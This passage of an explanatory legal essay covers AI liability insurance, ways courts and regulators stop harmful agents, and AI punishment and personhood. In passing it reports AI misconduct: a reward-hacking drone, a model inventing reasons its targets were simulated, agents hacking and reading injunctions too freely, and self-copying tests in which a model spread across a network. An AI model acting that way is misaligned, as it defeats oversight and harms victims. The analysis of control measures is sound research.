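Supporters of robot personhood answer that manufacturers and users could pay into a fund for each robot. Wagner compares this to minimum capital for companies and thinks compulsory insurance would be more efficient. But manufacturers and users would still escape liability for any damage above the insured amount. If the forklift company's policy covered $400,000 and nobody else were liable, the victim of a $1 million accident would bear the other $600,000. A legislature may have reasons to limit manufacturers' liability, but Wagner argues that it should do so openly, not as a side effect of making robots persons.

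Wagner's conclusion changes if users can assemble a robot from hardware and software made by different companies, or alter its safety features. The victim may then be unable to tell which part caused the accident. If the robot itself were liable and had an insurer, the victim could claim from that insurer, which would then have to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In 2018, Wagner called this a "one-stop-shop" and thought it would make sense only once such robots became common.

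Many AI agents now fit that description. Leibo and colleagues note that one company may supply an agent's base model, another train it further and a third provide the data. Wagner's case for separate liability is therefore stronger for these agents than it was for the robots of 2018. His case remains weak for an agent that a single company builds, hosts and sells.

Victims could have the same convenience without AI personhood. A statute could require whoever registers an agent to insure it, and let victims claim directly from the insurer. It could also leave the developer and owner liable for anything above the insured amount.

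### What insurers will cover

Compulsory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. In the spring of 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the startup Armilla, that covers losses when AI tools such as chatbots perform worse than expected. But much of the industry has been moving away from such coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. In August, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks.

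*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, AI exclusions were spreading through two common kinds of business insurance: general liability insurance, which covers injury and damage to others, and insurance for professional mistakes. Most policyholders had not checked whether they were still covered. Erin Kenneally likewise says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies have not bought separate AI insurance. Kenneally's company aims to provide insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so it benefits from concern about gaps in coverage.

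Policies without an exclusion may not pay either. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) warns that conventional policies were not designed for AI agents and that disputes may already be forming. According to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026), cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, and agents raise new questions about when to pay. For instance, if a company's own agent uses a valid password to delete a customer's records, it is unclear whether that counts as a hack.

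In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects the new exclusions to cause disputes. Businesses now use AI to draft advertisements and screen job applicants. If a policy excludes losses "arising out of" AI, an insurer might refuse to cover a claim over a defamatory advertisement because a chatbot helped to write it.

Some startups see an opportunity in the exclusions. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a San Francisco company, has raised $10 million to monitor all the AI agents a business runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Shavell's analysis favours this arrangement because the insurer can see how careful its customer is. But ten accidents like the forklift company's would cost as much as Harbor has raised.

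Insurers have good reason to be cautious even when they can observe each customer, because many customers' AI agents could fail at once. Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 forklift companies, each with a monitor and a 2% yearly risk of a $1 million accident. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 a year and needs roughly $20 million in premiums to pay for them. But if all the companies use the same model, and a flaw makes every agent fail together, the insurer might have no claims for decades and then 1,000 in a single year. The average yearly cost is the same, but the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion at once.

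A law that required full insurance today could therefore effectively ban agents that no insurer will cover. That might be reasonable for agents that control dangerous machinery, but it would be excessive for most office work. A legislature could instead require a moderate amount of private insurance and have the whole industry share the cost of larger accidents. American law does this for nuclear power. Each operator of a large reactor buys private insurance, and if the damages from an accident exceed that coverage, all the operators contribute, up to a limit set by statute.

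## How could a court or regulator stop a harmful AI system?

Insurance pays for accidents but doesn't prevent more of them, so the victims of an agent that is still doing harm need someone to stop it. Incapacitation, which means removing the agent's ability to act, can work even when the threat of loss doesn't deter the agent.

Suppose an A-corp's agent collects unpaid bills for shops and begins to demand money from people who owe nothing. A regulator could have limited in advance what the agent may do. Once the harm has begun, a court could order the company to stop, freeze its funds, have its servers switched off, or dissolve the company.

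### Limits set in advance

The law protects children partly by limiting which contracts bind them. In England, a trader who sells to a minor can generally enforce payment only for necessaries, meaning things suited to the minor's actual needs. In *Nash v Inman* (1908), a tailor sued a Cambridge undergraduate who had ordered clothes including eleven fancy waistcoats. The tailor lost because the student already had enough clothes from his father.

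A legislature could make an AI agent's contracts above £1,000 unenforceable unless a human countersigns them. No official would have to police this rule, because traders who expected not to be paid would refuse the sale.

Company law once had a similar limit but has mostly abandoned it. In 1875 the House of Lords held that a company formed to make railway equipment could not validly contract to finance a railway in Belgium. The rule hurt trading partners who had not studied the company's founding documents, and British law now usually lets them enforce such contracts. Checking an AI agent's limits could be much easier, since a supplier's software could read the agent's signed permissions automatically. But limits on contracts don't prevent acts that require no contract, such as the bill collector sending a threatening letter.

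If an activity requires a licence, a regulator can stop it by withdrawing the licence. On 24 October 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Three weeks earlier, another car had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Cruise took its driverless cars off California's roads and, within days, stopped operating them nationwide.

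That suspension worked because one company controlled all the cars and wanted to keep doing business in the state. General-purpose agents are harder to license. The bill collector might start giving debtors legal advice without anyone deciding that it should, so nobody would have applied for a licence.

A legislature could also bar AI systems from some activities, such as buying weapons, as Salib and Goldstein propose. Arms dealers would have to enforce that ban by refusing the sale, so it would fail if a dealer did not check whether the buyer was an AI system or knowingly sold to one.

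### Authority that runs out

A regulator has to notice a problem before it can withdraw a licence. A permission with an expiry date ends by itself unless somebody renews it. Blycha and colleagues rely on this in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a scheme they published in November 2026. It combines their register of AI systems with contracts that software can check:

1. The person responsible for an agent sets out in a contract what the agent may do.
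2. The agent receives a digital credential that carries these limits and expires.
3. Before each significant act, checking software outside the agent's control allows the act, refuses it or refers it for a decision, for instance to a human.
4. The other party's software makes its own check before dealing with the agent.
5. When somebody with the authority to do so revokes the credential, the credentials of all the agent's sub-agents lapse too.

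An agent cut off from its principal would lose its authority when its credential expired, or when it had gone too long without reporting back. Banks, sellers and other participants would then refuse to deal with it at "every governed boundary", as Blycha and colleagues put it. The ownerless agent that pays its own server bills for years would no longer find companies willing to accept its payments.

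Expiry also limits the damage when companies are slow to learn of a revocation. Suppose the bill collector sends one demand a minute through a messaging company that has not heard about the revocation. The agent could send up to 1,440 more demands if its credential lasts a day, but only ten if it lasts ten minutes. Very short-lived credentials could stop harmless agents whenever the network failed, though, which would be dangerous in a hospital. Where stopping an agent completely would cause serious losses, Blycha and colleagues would narrow its permissions instead.

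Revoking an agent's authority does not always release the principal. In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), a husband had led a tradesman to believe that his wife could buy goods on his behalf. The husband then became insane, which ended her authority, but he still owed the tradesman for her later purchases because the tradesman had not known of the insanity. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a revocation on their register would count as notice to everyone only if legislation said so.

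The scheme has no effect on an agent that runs on a private computer and deals with people who do not check. It also depends on good drafting, since a spending limit and a list of approved customers would not stop an agent from misleading those customers about prices. Blycha and colleagues are running simulations to measure how much harm the scheme would prevent but have not published results. They expect the benefit to grow with the share of agents registered, so the earliest adopters would probably gain the least.

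### Orders written for people

If the bill collector does harm anyway, a court can issue an injunction. People who disobey one risk a fine or prison for contempt of court.

In *Remedies for Robots*, Lemley and Casey (2019) see one advantage in applying injunctions to robots, which will comply once somebody has turned the order into code. But orders to humans come with unwritten exceptions. If a judge forbids a man to cut down trees on a piece of land, no court will punish him for felling a rotten one that is about to hit his neighbour's house. A robot needs that exception in its code, and judges cannot foresee every exception.

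Lemley and Casey describe engineers who were training a drone to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever the drone left the circle, someone switched it off and carried it back inside. The algorithm learned that flying out was the best way to reach the centre when the drone was near the edge.

A court order could have similar unintended effects. An absolute ban on hitting pedestrians might lead a self-driving car to avoid city streets and add to the traffic on crowded freeways. An order to ignore a fact can also cause errors. Men reoffend more often than women, so a program that must predict reoffending without considering sex will overestimate the risk that women will reoffend.

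The order may also go to someone who cannot carry it out. A robot's owner is the most likely defendant, but most owners do not know how to rewrite the robot's software and may not have the right to. They can only ask the supplier to change it or stop using the robot.

Part of this argument is out of date. A current language model can read a judge's order in English and would probably recognize that it does not protect a rotten tree. The newer danger is that an agent will interpret an order too freely. An agent under an injunction might find poor reasons to believe that the injunction did not apply, just as Mythos 5 found invalid reasons to believe that its targets were simulated.

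American federal courts cannot order a defendant just to obey the law, because an injunction has to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail. For a self-driving car, Lemley and Casey give the example of an order to stop if the chance that a pedestrian is about to enter the intersection exceeds 0.2%. They think courts will likely compromise by requiring a result and letting the company decide how to achieve it. They also want companies to have time to test the change before making it.

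The injunction LASST wants against further hacking by OpenAI's agents comes close to an order to obey the law. An order to keep monitoring software running and to keep test machines off the internet would be easier to check, and OpenAI's staff could carry it out without predicting what an agent will do. The same choice between a broad order and a specific one could arise in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

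### Monitors, retraining and deletion

A court may need an outside monitor to check that a company complies with its orders. In American cases about prisons and school segregation, judges appointed "special masters" to oversee institutions, and when general orders failed, the judges often issued more detailed ones. Lemley and Casey can imagine the same happening as judges try to adjust an algorithm, but they note that such injunctions are among the most criticised. A monitor at an AI company would need technical staff, and direct access to the logs so that the company couldn't hide a breach by choosing what the monitor saw.

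A court can also order the developer to change the system. Developers can often send the change over the internet to products that customers already have. In *TiVo v. EchoStar* (2006), a Texas court found that EchoStar's video recorders infringed a patent. It ordered the company to stop infringing and to disable the recording function in most of the machines already in people's homes. EchoStar sent out redesigned software instead, and the court held it in contempt of both orders. In 2011 an appeals court upheld only the contempt finding on the order to disable the function. Breach of that order was easier to prove because it named a specific act.

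Retraining a language model is much less certain to work than disabling a recording function. The developer may be unable to make the model unlearn something, and a model that passes the court's tests may still misbehave in situations the tests didn't cover.

A regulator that does not trust retraining can order a company to delete the system. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, did this in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company misled customers about its use of facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The order gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

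The order concerned how the company had obtained its data, not anything the models had done, but it shows that a regulator can require a company to destroy a trained model. A false statement that the model was destroyed could lead to a prosecution for perjury, which gives the people who sign it a reason to make sure the model is gone. Such an order works poorly once a company has sold or published the model, because it does not bind everyone who has a copy.

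Lemley and Casey call permanently shutting down a system the "robot death penalty". This means destroying every copy of its code, since any remaining copy would probably do the same harm. It would also destroy whatever the system does well, so they would reserve it for systems that do more harm than good and that no milder measure can fix.

Switching a system off and keeping a sealed copy would often be better than deleting it. Engineers could study what went wrong, the court would keep its evidence, and a judge who had made a mistake could reverse it. The copy would also leave more options open if deletion turned out to be capable of wronging the AI system itself.

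### Cutting off money and computers

Injunctions and deletion orders depend on an owner or developer who fears the court. If there is none, a court can turn to the companies whose services the agent needs.

| Order | Who carries it out | What it achieves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze or seize funds | Banks and issuers of digital tokens | The agent cannot spend the money, and victims may recover it | Only the agent has the key to its digital wallet |
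| Suspend accounts | Telephone, email and payment companies | The agent loses contact with its victims | It opens new accounts under another name |
| Suspend computing | The cloud company or the model's host | The agent stops running there | A copy runs somewhere else |
| Dissolve the company | A liquidator and the company registry | The company can no longer trade, and a human controls its assets | The AI manager moves to a new company |

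These orders work best when issued together and without warning. English courts can freeze a defendant's assets before telling the defendant, who might otherwise move the money. An AI agent could move its money in seconds and might copy itself to another cloud company's servers. A court that wanted to stop the bill collector should therefore send its orders to the bank, the messaging company and the cloud company at the same time.

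Cloud companies may be able to act fastest. Blycha and colleagues describe a hardware design from the chipmaker NVIDIA that monitors agents from outside the computer they run on. NVIDIA states that the design can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted area. A cloud company could use such controls to carry out a revocation, but the controls would not affect agents running on other people's machines.

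Dissolution is slower. In Britain the government can ask a court to wind up a company in the public interest, and a liquidator then takes control of its property. For an A-corp, the liquidator's first task would be to replace the AI manager's private key. Otherwise the manager could keep making payments after the company had lost its right to trade.

### Arresting a ship

Maritime courts have long dealt with owners who are far away or hard to identify. They allow an action in rem, which is a lawsuit against a thing, such as a ship, instead of against its owner. It usually goes like this:

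1. The claimant sues the ship in a country where it has docked.
2. The court issues a warrant. A marshal serves it on the ship, which may then not leave.
3. The owner normally comes forward and provides a guarantee, because an idle ship loses money every day. The ship sails and the lawsuit continues.
4. If nobody comes forward, the court can sell the ship and divide the money among the claimants. The buyer takes the ship free of earlier claims.

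Arresting a ship therefore often works by making its owner come forward. Even an innocent owner can lose the ship. In 1844 the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel*, whose captain had attacked other vessels without the owners' approval. The owners got only their cargo back.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could treat an ownerless AI agent similarly, by seizing its operating capital or "arresting" its core software. Seizing the capital is a close parallel. If the agent earns money for a hidden owner, freezing its account might bring that owner to court, and if it has no owner, the money can go to the victims.

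The comparison with arresting a ship is weaker for software, because a ship can be in only one port, while seizing one copy of an agent leaves the other copies running. Surrendering one copy to a victim has the same problem. A server or a bank account is more like a ship, because a court can take it away from the agent.

Michalski (2018) argues that courts need a new kind of jurisdiction, "in robotam", for lawsuits over robots, and that without it people injured by robots would face insurmountable procedural hurdles. Existing rules on jurisdiction over property may be enough for money or a server inside the country. An agent whose copies run in several countries at once is harder to deal with, because no single court has power over all of them.

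### Ooki DAO

In 2019 the company bZeroX began operating trading software on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone with a digital wallet could use it to bet on the prices of virtual currencies, partly with borrowed money. The company held administrator keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and direct the funds. In August 2021 it handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation, later named Ooki DAO, whose token holders could vote on how to run the software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders expected the transfer to protect the business from regulators.

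The CFTC sued the DAO itself in 2022. The judge allowed the agency to deliver the court papers through the DAO's online forum, as National Law Review's *Ooki DAO Person Can Be Sued* reports. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO.

The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. In the *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), William Orrick, a federal judge in California, held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, roughly like a club that has never registered as a company, so the CFTC could sue it.

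The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Judgment* (2023) imposed a penalty of $643,542 on the DAO, or $214,514 for each of three violations. It also permanently barred the DAO from trading in CFTC-regulated markets and from registering with the agency, and required it to take down its website.

The judgment required any company in the United States that hosted the website or had registered its domain name to remove the pages under the company's control once it learned of the order, so enforcement did not rely on the DAO to obey. Such a company also had to preserve documents and tell the CFTC about any other Ooki websites. Orrick wrote that shutting down the website "may be the only way of ensuring the permanent injunction has any effect".

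The ruling that the DAO was a person is a limited precedent for AI systems, although the CFTC (2023) called it "precedent-setting". Nobody defended the DAO, so Orrick had to assume that the facts in the CFTC's complaint were true. The ruling also depended on a group of token holders who could vote to change the software or suspend trading. An AI agent that runs alone has no members, so it would not be an association. The CFTC could also pursue the founders, whom a separate order had found liable for the DAO's debts.

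The order against web hosts is a more useful model. A court could use the same wording against companies that host an AI agent, whether or not the agent is a legal person. The order does not bind hosts abroad, though. Removing a website also does not erase the trading software from the blockchain, so a skilled user might still reach it directly.

### Tornado Cash

Ooki DAO's token holders could still change its software, but the developers of Tornado Cash deliberately gave up that power over the main part of theirs. Tornado Cash is a "mixer", which hides where virtual money comes from. A user might deposit 100 units of a currency in a shared pool and later withdraw 100 units to a different address. If many people use the pool, outsiders cannot tell which withdrawal belongs to which deposit. In 2020, the developers removed their control over the pools in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants.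 After that, nobody could change or delete the software that ran them.

Some people used the mixer Tornado Cash for lawful privacy. One donated to the Ukrainian war effort through it because he feared that Russian hackers would target him. But a North Korean hacking group used it to launder more than $455 million, according to the US Treasury, as reported in Fidelity's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*. In August 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which forbade Americans to deal with it, and six users sued.

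In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority under a 1977 sanctions law. The law lets the government block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable pool software was not property, because nobody could own it. The trial court had compared the software to a vending machine, which also deals with customers automatically, but the appeals court replied that a vending machine has an owner (Venable, *A Legal Whirlwind Settles*, 2025).

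The sanctions had never stopped the software. In a passage quoted by Molly White, the court noted that the North Korean hackers were "not actually blocked from retrieving their assets". The sanctions influenced people and companies that feared American law. The website GitHub took down Tornado Cash's code, and Circle, which issues a digital token worth one dollar, froze tokens at the sanctioned addresses.

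The Treasury did not appeal. It removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025, citing "novel legal and policy issues", as Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports. The Treasury told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that the case was now moot, meaning that nothing was left to decide. The judge disagreed, and in April 2025 he ruled that the listing was unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

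Prosecutors had more success against one of the developers, Roman Storm. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

The appeals court's decision covers only unchangeable software under one sanctions law, and Willett suggested that Congress might update that law. The Treasury may still be able to sanction software that somebody can change. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that DAOs may expose themselves to sanctions by complying with legislation that requires them to keep their software upgradeable. Developers may be safer from sanctions if they give up control completely, which is the wrong incentive. A legislature could make anyone who releases an AI agent liable for failing to keep a reliable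 way to stop it.

### When nobody can carry out the order

An order to stop an AI system works only if a person or intermediary, such as a host, a bank or a registry, can carry it out. For comparison, a marshal could hold a ship in port, and a web host could remove Ooki DAO's pages, but nobody could obey an order to switch off Tornado Cash's pools.

Most AI agents can be stopped at several points. Thousands of computers keep the Ethereum blockchain running, and no single operator can remove a program from it. But a large AI model usually runs on specialised chips in a data centre, and somebody owns the chips and pays for the electricity. The *Van Loon* decision would therefore be little obstacle to an order requiring a cloud company to shut down an ownerless agent, because the machine it runs on has an owner.

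An agent that could break into computers and copy itself onto them would be much harder to stop. Blycha and colleagues report that in Anthropic's October 2026 tests of self-copying, an openly available model spread to all eight computers in a small network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the break-in itself trivially easy. Each generation of copies left notes for the next, and the success rate for getting a model running on new hardware rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% in later generations. The researchers expected that by the end of 2026, models small enough to run on internet-connected devices would be able to do this.

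Blycha and colleagues concede that their architecture would not prevent the break-ins. The architecture would make it harder for the copies to buy anything, but copies that use stolen computers may not need to buy much.

Courts have dealt with a simpler version of this problem. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that a court in Texas had authorised the FBI to remove hackers' programs from hundreds of American computers that ran Microsoft's email server software. US authorities could not reach the hackers, and many owners had not removed the programs themselves. The FBI sent a command through each program that made the server delete that program.

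The court let the FBI act directly on the computers, so the FBI did not need anyone to obey an order. But the operation did not reach computers abroad or repair the flaw that had let the hackers in. It also relied on knowing exactly where each program was stored and how to send it commands. An AI agent could defeat this method by moving its files or changing its passwords, and investigators would have to find its copies faster than it could make new ones.

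## Can an AI system be punished, and what protection would it be owed?

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in defining punishment as a legal authority deliberately imposing something normally considered unpleasant on an offender for breaking a legal rule. A criminal conviction also declares that the offender did wrong. By Hart's definition, a hospital that detains a dangerous psychiatric patient is not punishing him, and a court that orders a careless driver to pay damages is not punishing the driver. The FBI was also not punishing the hackers' programs when it deleted them from other people's servers.

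A court can therefore stop an AI agent and give its money to the victims without convicting it. Anyone who wants to apply criminal law to AI systems has to show what a conviction would add.

### What a crime requires

Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. A guest who leaves a party with someone else's umbrella, believing it is her own, is not guilty of theft. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states drew on, distinguishes four guilty states of mind: acting on purpose, acting knowingly, consciously ignoring a serious risk (recklessness), and failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed (negligence). The act must also be voluntary, so someone who kicks a bystander during a seizure commits no crime.

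Judges long doubted that companies could commit crimes, because companies have no minds. The US Supreme Court rejected that doubt in 1909. The New York Central railroad had published a rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit, but refunded 5 cents to sugar refiners. A federal law banned such rebates and made railroads criminally liable for what their agents did within the scope of their jobs. The trial court fined the railroad $108,000, and the railroad objected that this punished innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court replied that companies handled most business, and that exempting them from punishment would leave the government almost no effective way to control them.

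In that case, the court attributed the guilty mind of the railroad's managers to the company. A legislature could use the same method for AI. If a developer built an agent to steal, the law could attribute the developer's intent to the agent. But the developer would already be guilty of theft, so convicting the agent as well would add little. The difficult cases are those in which no human has a guilty mind that the law could attribute to the AI.

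### For and against convicting AI

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal law scholar, is perhaps the best-known defender of criminal liability for AI. In a 2010 article, Hallevy argued that if an AI system meets every element of an offence, including the required mental state, nothing should prevent its conviction. People could be guilty too, such as a programmer whose software makes a robot burn down a factory. Hallevy also adapted criminal sentences for AI. Deletion would replace the death penalty, a fixed period out of use would replace prison, and an AI system could do community service.

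Convicting a company is legally different from convicting an AI system. A company acts through human beings, and its conviction usually rests on what at least one of them did and intended. Hallevy saw "no substantive legal difference" between the two, as Abbott and Sarch report, but he wants to convict an AI system based on its own state of mind, which the railroad case did not require.

*Robot Criminals* (Hu, 2019) sets stricter conditions. The robot must be able to make morally significant decisions, explain them to humans and act without immediate supervision. An earlier chapter, *Robot Criminal Liability Revisited* (Hu, 2018), describes a robot doctor that refuses to resuscitate a dying patient, against his wishes and his family's, after calculating that resuscitation would give him only a 0.1% chance of living another week. The robot has weighed reasons and can state them, so a court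 could judge whether its decision fell below society's minimum moral standards. Hu would leave the manufacturer, trainer and owner liable for any crimes of their own, and thinks the robot's liability might help to identify guilty people.

Current language models can explain such a decision fluently, so they come closer to meeting these conditions than the robots of 2019 did. But a model may give reasons that played no part in its decision. A court would need evidence that the explanation was accurate before treating it as a confession.

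Abbott and Sarch find the strongest case for punishing AI in what they call a Hard AI Crime, where an AI system does something that would be a crime if a human did it, and the law cannot sensibly trace the crime to any person. In their hypothetical example, two expert programmers separately contribute code to a self-driving car. Their contributions interact in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and the car starts deliberately hitting people in striped shirts.

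A legislature could try to close such gaps by criminalizing every small lapse by a programmer. Abbott and Sarch reject this because the police would then have to search software companies for evidence of inattention. They conclude that a decent criminal law will always leave some harms for which no individual is guilty.

They adapt the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention to decide whether the car had a guilty mind. Someone who intends a result checks whether they are succeeding and adjusts their conduct to make the result more likely. If the pedestrian jumps aside and the car swerves after him, it behaves as though it intends to hit him, whereas a car that only predicts a collision would not swerve after him.

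The test is harder to apply when the car has a different goal. For example, a car might hit pedestrians to remove the shadows they cast on the road, because it drives more reliably without shadows. Abbott and Sarch suspect that a court should still treat the car as hitting people on purpose, since it does so as a means to its goal. Similarly, a man who kills a relative only to inherit her money still kills her on purpose.

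A legislature could also avoid the problem by making AI systems subject to strict liability offences, which require no guilty mind. These offences would still require a voluntary act, and it is unclear what that means for software. Abbott and Sarch suggest imposing a duty on AI systems to avoid certain harms, so that the offence would be failing to perform that duty.

They show that the law could punish AI but conclude that it should not. Modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with wider civil liability, would bring much the same benefits and disrupt the law less. One such change would be to make it an offence to recklessly release or test a dangerous system.

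In the striped-shirt car case, then, nobody is guilty of a crime, since both programmers took reasonable care. This seems acceptable, because people already die in accidents for which nobody deserves to go to prison. The car's victims could still seek compensation from the manufacturer, and a regulator could take the cars off the road.

### What punishment could achieve

Punishment can deter an AI system only if the system responds to threats, and experiments so far give little reason to rely on that. Abbott and Sarch doubt that AI systems would respond, but they think punishing one could still deter people. A developer who might lose a valuable system has a reason to build it more carefully.

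English law once put pressure on owners through the "deodand", an object that had caused a death and that its owner had to forfeit or pay for. After the railways arrived, juries began to demand large sums for locomotives. In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand and gave the families of people killed through someone's fault a right to claim compensation. A railway could still have to pay for carelessness, but the money went to the family. Punishing an AI system to deter its owner has the same weakness as the deodand, because a claim against the owner deters the owner more directly.

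Incapacitation works even if the offender cannot feel. If a court has every copy of an agent deleted, that agent cannot offend again. But a court can order deletion without proving guilt, and if it waited for a criminal trial, a dangerous agent might keep running for months.

Reform could work better for AI systems than it does for people. A developer can change the model itself, test the result and install the new version everywhere, whereas a prisoner who takes a course in anger management may not learn from it. Retraining is unreliable, but convicting the system would not make it more reliable. A regulator could require the change without a conviction, just as it requires a carmaker to repair faulty brakes.

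Retribution means giving offenders what they deserve, even if it prevents no further crime. It makes little sense for an entity that has no interests, because nothing a court does to it can be bad for it. Some philosophers think that frustrating a being's goals can harm it even if it feels nothing. If they are right, taking an AI agent's money might be a real penalty. Abbott and Sarch assume that AI systems have neither feelings nor interests, so their case for punishing AI does not rely on retribution.

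### Revenge and blame

Public condemnation, more than any other aim of punishment, distinguishes a criminal conviction from a civil order. It shows victims that the state takes the wrong done to them seriously. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argued in *Revenge Against Robots* (2018) that a robot's victims may need revenge on the robot itself for psychological satisfaction. Someone attacked by a humanoid robot may feel that an insurance payment does not address the wrong.

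Surveys published in 2021 by Gabriel Lima and colleagues provide some evidence that people want to punish AI systems. Respondents wished to punish automated agents even though they did not think the agents had mental states, and they did not expect the punishment to deter the agents or achieve retribution. In *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025), Ungless, Horne and Ross argue that researchers still understand this desire poorly, and they warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's response to AI harm fails to meet public expectations. Survey answers also don't show that a real victim would feel better after a court had deleted a program.

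Abbott and Sarch raise several objections to punishing AI for the sake of victims. One is that it might encourage demands for mob justice. The philosopher David Lewis observed that if it is unjust for the public to demand blood, it is also unjust for the law to supply it. Another is that cruelty to robots might make people crueller to one another. The first objection is weaker for a machine that feels nothing, because nobody suffers to satisfy the public. The second depends on what the punishment looks like, and deleting a file does not look much like cruelty.

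A more serious danger is that punishing the AI system draws blame away from people. A company whose agent has defrauded pensioners could announce that a court had convicted and deleted the culprit, and then sell the next version. Hu answers that convicting a robot absolves nobody else. This is legally correct, but prosecutors have limited time, and a company would gladly help them convict its software instead of its directors. Leibo and colleagues warn that designers can exploit people's habit of responding to machines as if they were persons; a company could, for instance, have its agent apologise tearfully to its victims in court.

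A judge could instead give victims much of what Mulligan wants in a judgment against the company, by describing what the agent did, naming the people who should have prevented it and stating that the victims were wronged.

### Duties without rights

Even if AI systems should not face criminal trials, they might still owe duties under civil and regulatory law. O'Keefe and colleagues describe "legal actors" that would have duties but not necessarily rights. The main argument for such a status is that rights protect interests, so an agent without interests needs no rights, though the people it deals with still need protection from it. Leibo and colleagues also favour separating duties from rights.

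American slave law is the most disturbing precedent for such a status. The literary historian Jeannine DeLombard has argued that it recognised enslaved people as persons mainly when it accused them of crimes. In 1829, the Supreme Court of North Carolina overturned the conviction of John Mann, who had hired an enslaved woman called Lydia for a year and shot her when she ran away from a beating. In 1859, a federal court in Virginia tried an enslaved woman called Amy for stealing a letter from the mail. The defence argued that she was property and therefore not a "person" under the law. Roger Taney, the Chief Justice of the United States and a judge in the case, held that she was both and that the court could punish her like any other person.

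Two years earlier, Taney had written the Supreme Court's decision in *Dred Scott*. It held that Black Americans could not be citizens and that Scott therefore could not sue for his freedom in the federal courts, where Amy could still be a defendant.

The comparison is limited because enslaved people were human beings whom the law wronged terribly, and nobody can wrong a system without interests in that way. But the history shows how useful a one-sided status is to those in power. The state argued that Amy was a person so that it could punish her, while the defence argued that she was property to prevent the punishment. Companies that profit from AI agents would have a similar motive to avoid finding out whether those agents have interests.

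Other critics have the opposite worry, that AI systems given duties will also gain rights. American companies have gained constitutional rights gradually. In 1906, the Supreme Court gave them some protection against unreasonable searches, but not the right to withhold documents to avoid incriminating themselves. In 2014, four years after *Citizens United*, it also let a family-owned chain of craft shops rely on a federal law protecting religious freedom. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest (2024), a former federal judge, fears that a sentient AI system with unlimited free speech rights could manipulate people through widespread misinformation.

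The 1906 decision shows that courts can grant one right and refuse another. A legislature could likewise state that an AI agent's duties bring no other rights, although a court might still find rights in the constitution. Denying AI systems personhood would not prevent free speech claims. In a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, Character.AI argued that its users had a constitutional right to receive a chatbot's words, even if the chatbot was not legally speaking. The judge answered that the company had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" are speech, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*.

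### Full personhood for a few future systems

In that paper, published in November 2025, Heather Alexander, Jonathan Simon and Frédéric Pinard reject a halfway status. They judge each option by whether it would keep the law coherent, meaning free of contradictions and arbitrary exceptions.

They find that personhood for the AI systems of 2025 would create more contradictions than it removed. One reason is that copies and versions of a system are hard to tell apart. If a developer merged two AI persons, it would also be unclear whose debts survived. It is also unclear how a court could sanction a mathematical model that may run on a different server each time someone uses it. Forming a company around the model would help little, since firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic can already create subsidiaries. And if AI persons could own copyrights, one firm might create hundreds of them, each producing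 new works far faster than any human author.

Alexander and colleagues tentatively reach a different conclusion about some future systems, mainly because of how people may come to treat them. Someone may want to marry a companion robot or leave it an inheritance, but property cannot consent to a marriage or inherit money. Forming a company around the robot would not solve this problem, because the company would be a separate legal person and the robot would still be property. Similarly, if a man incorporates his art supply business, a court can later dissolve the company without ending the man's own legal personhood.

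Alexander and colleagues propose giving a few advanced AI systems the kind of personhood that human beings have. They see near consensus that a being is a person if it is sentient and can also act on moral reasons. Legislatures and courts would set the criteria with help from experts. The law would recognise a system's personhood because of what the system is, and could not withdraw it for convenience. An "existence certificate" could take the place of a birth certificate. Manufacturers could stay liable for such systems, much as employers can be liable for employees and parents for children. Courts would weigh the systems' rights against public safety.

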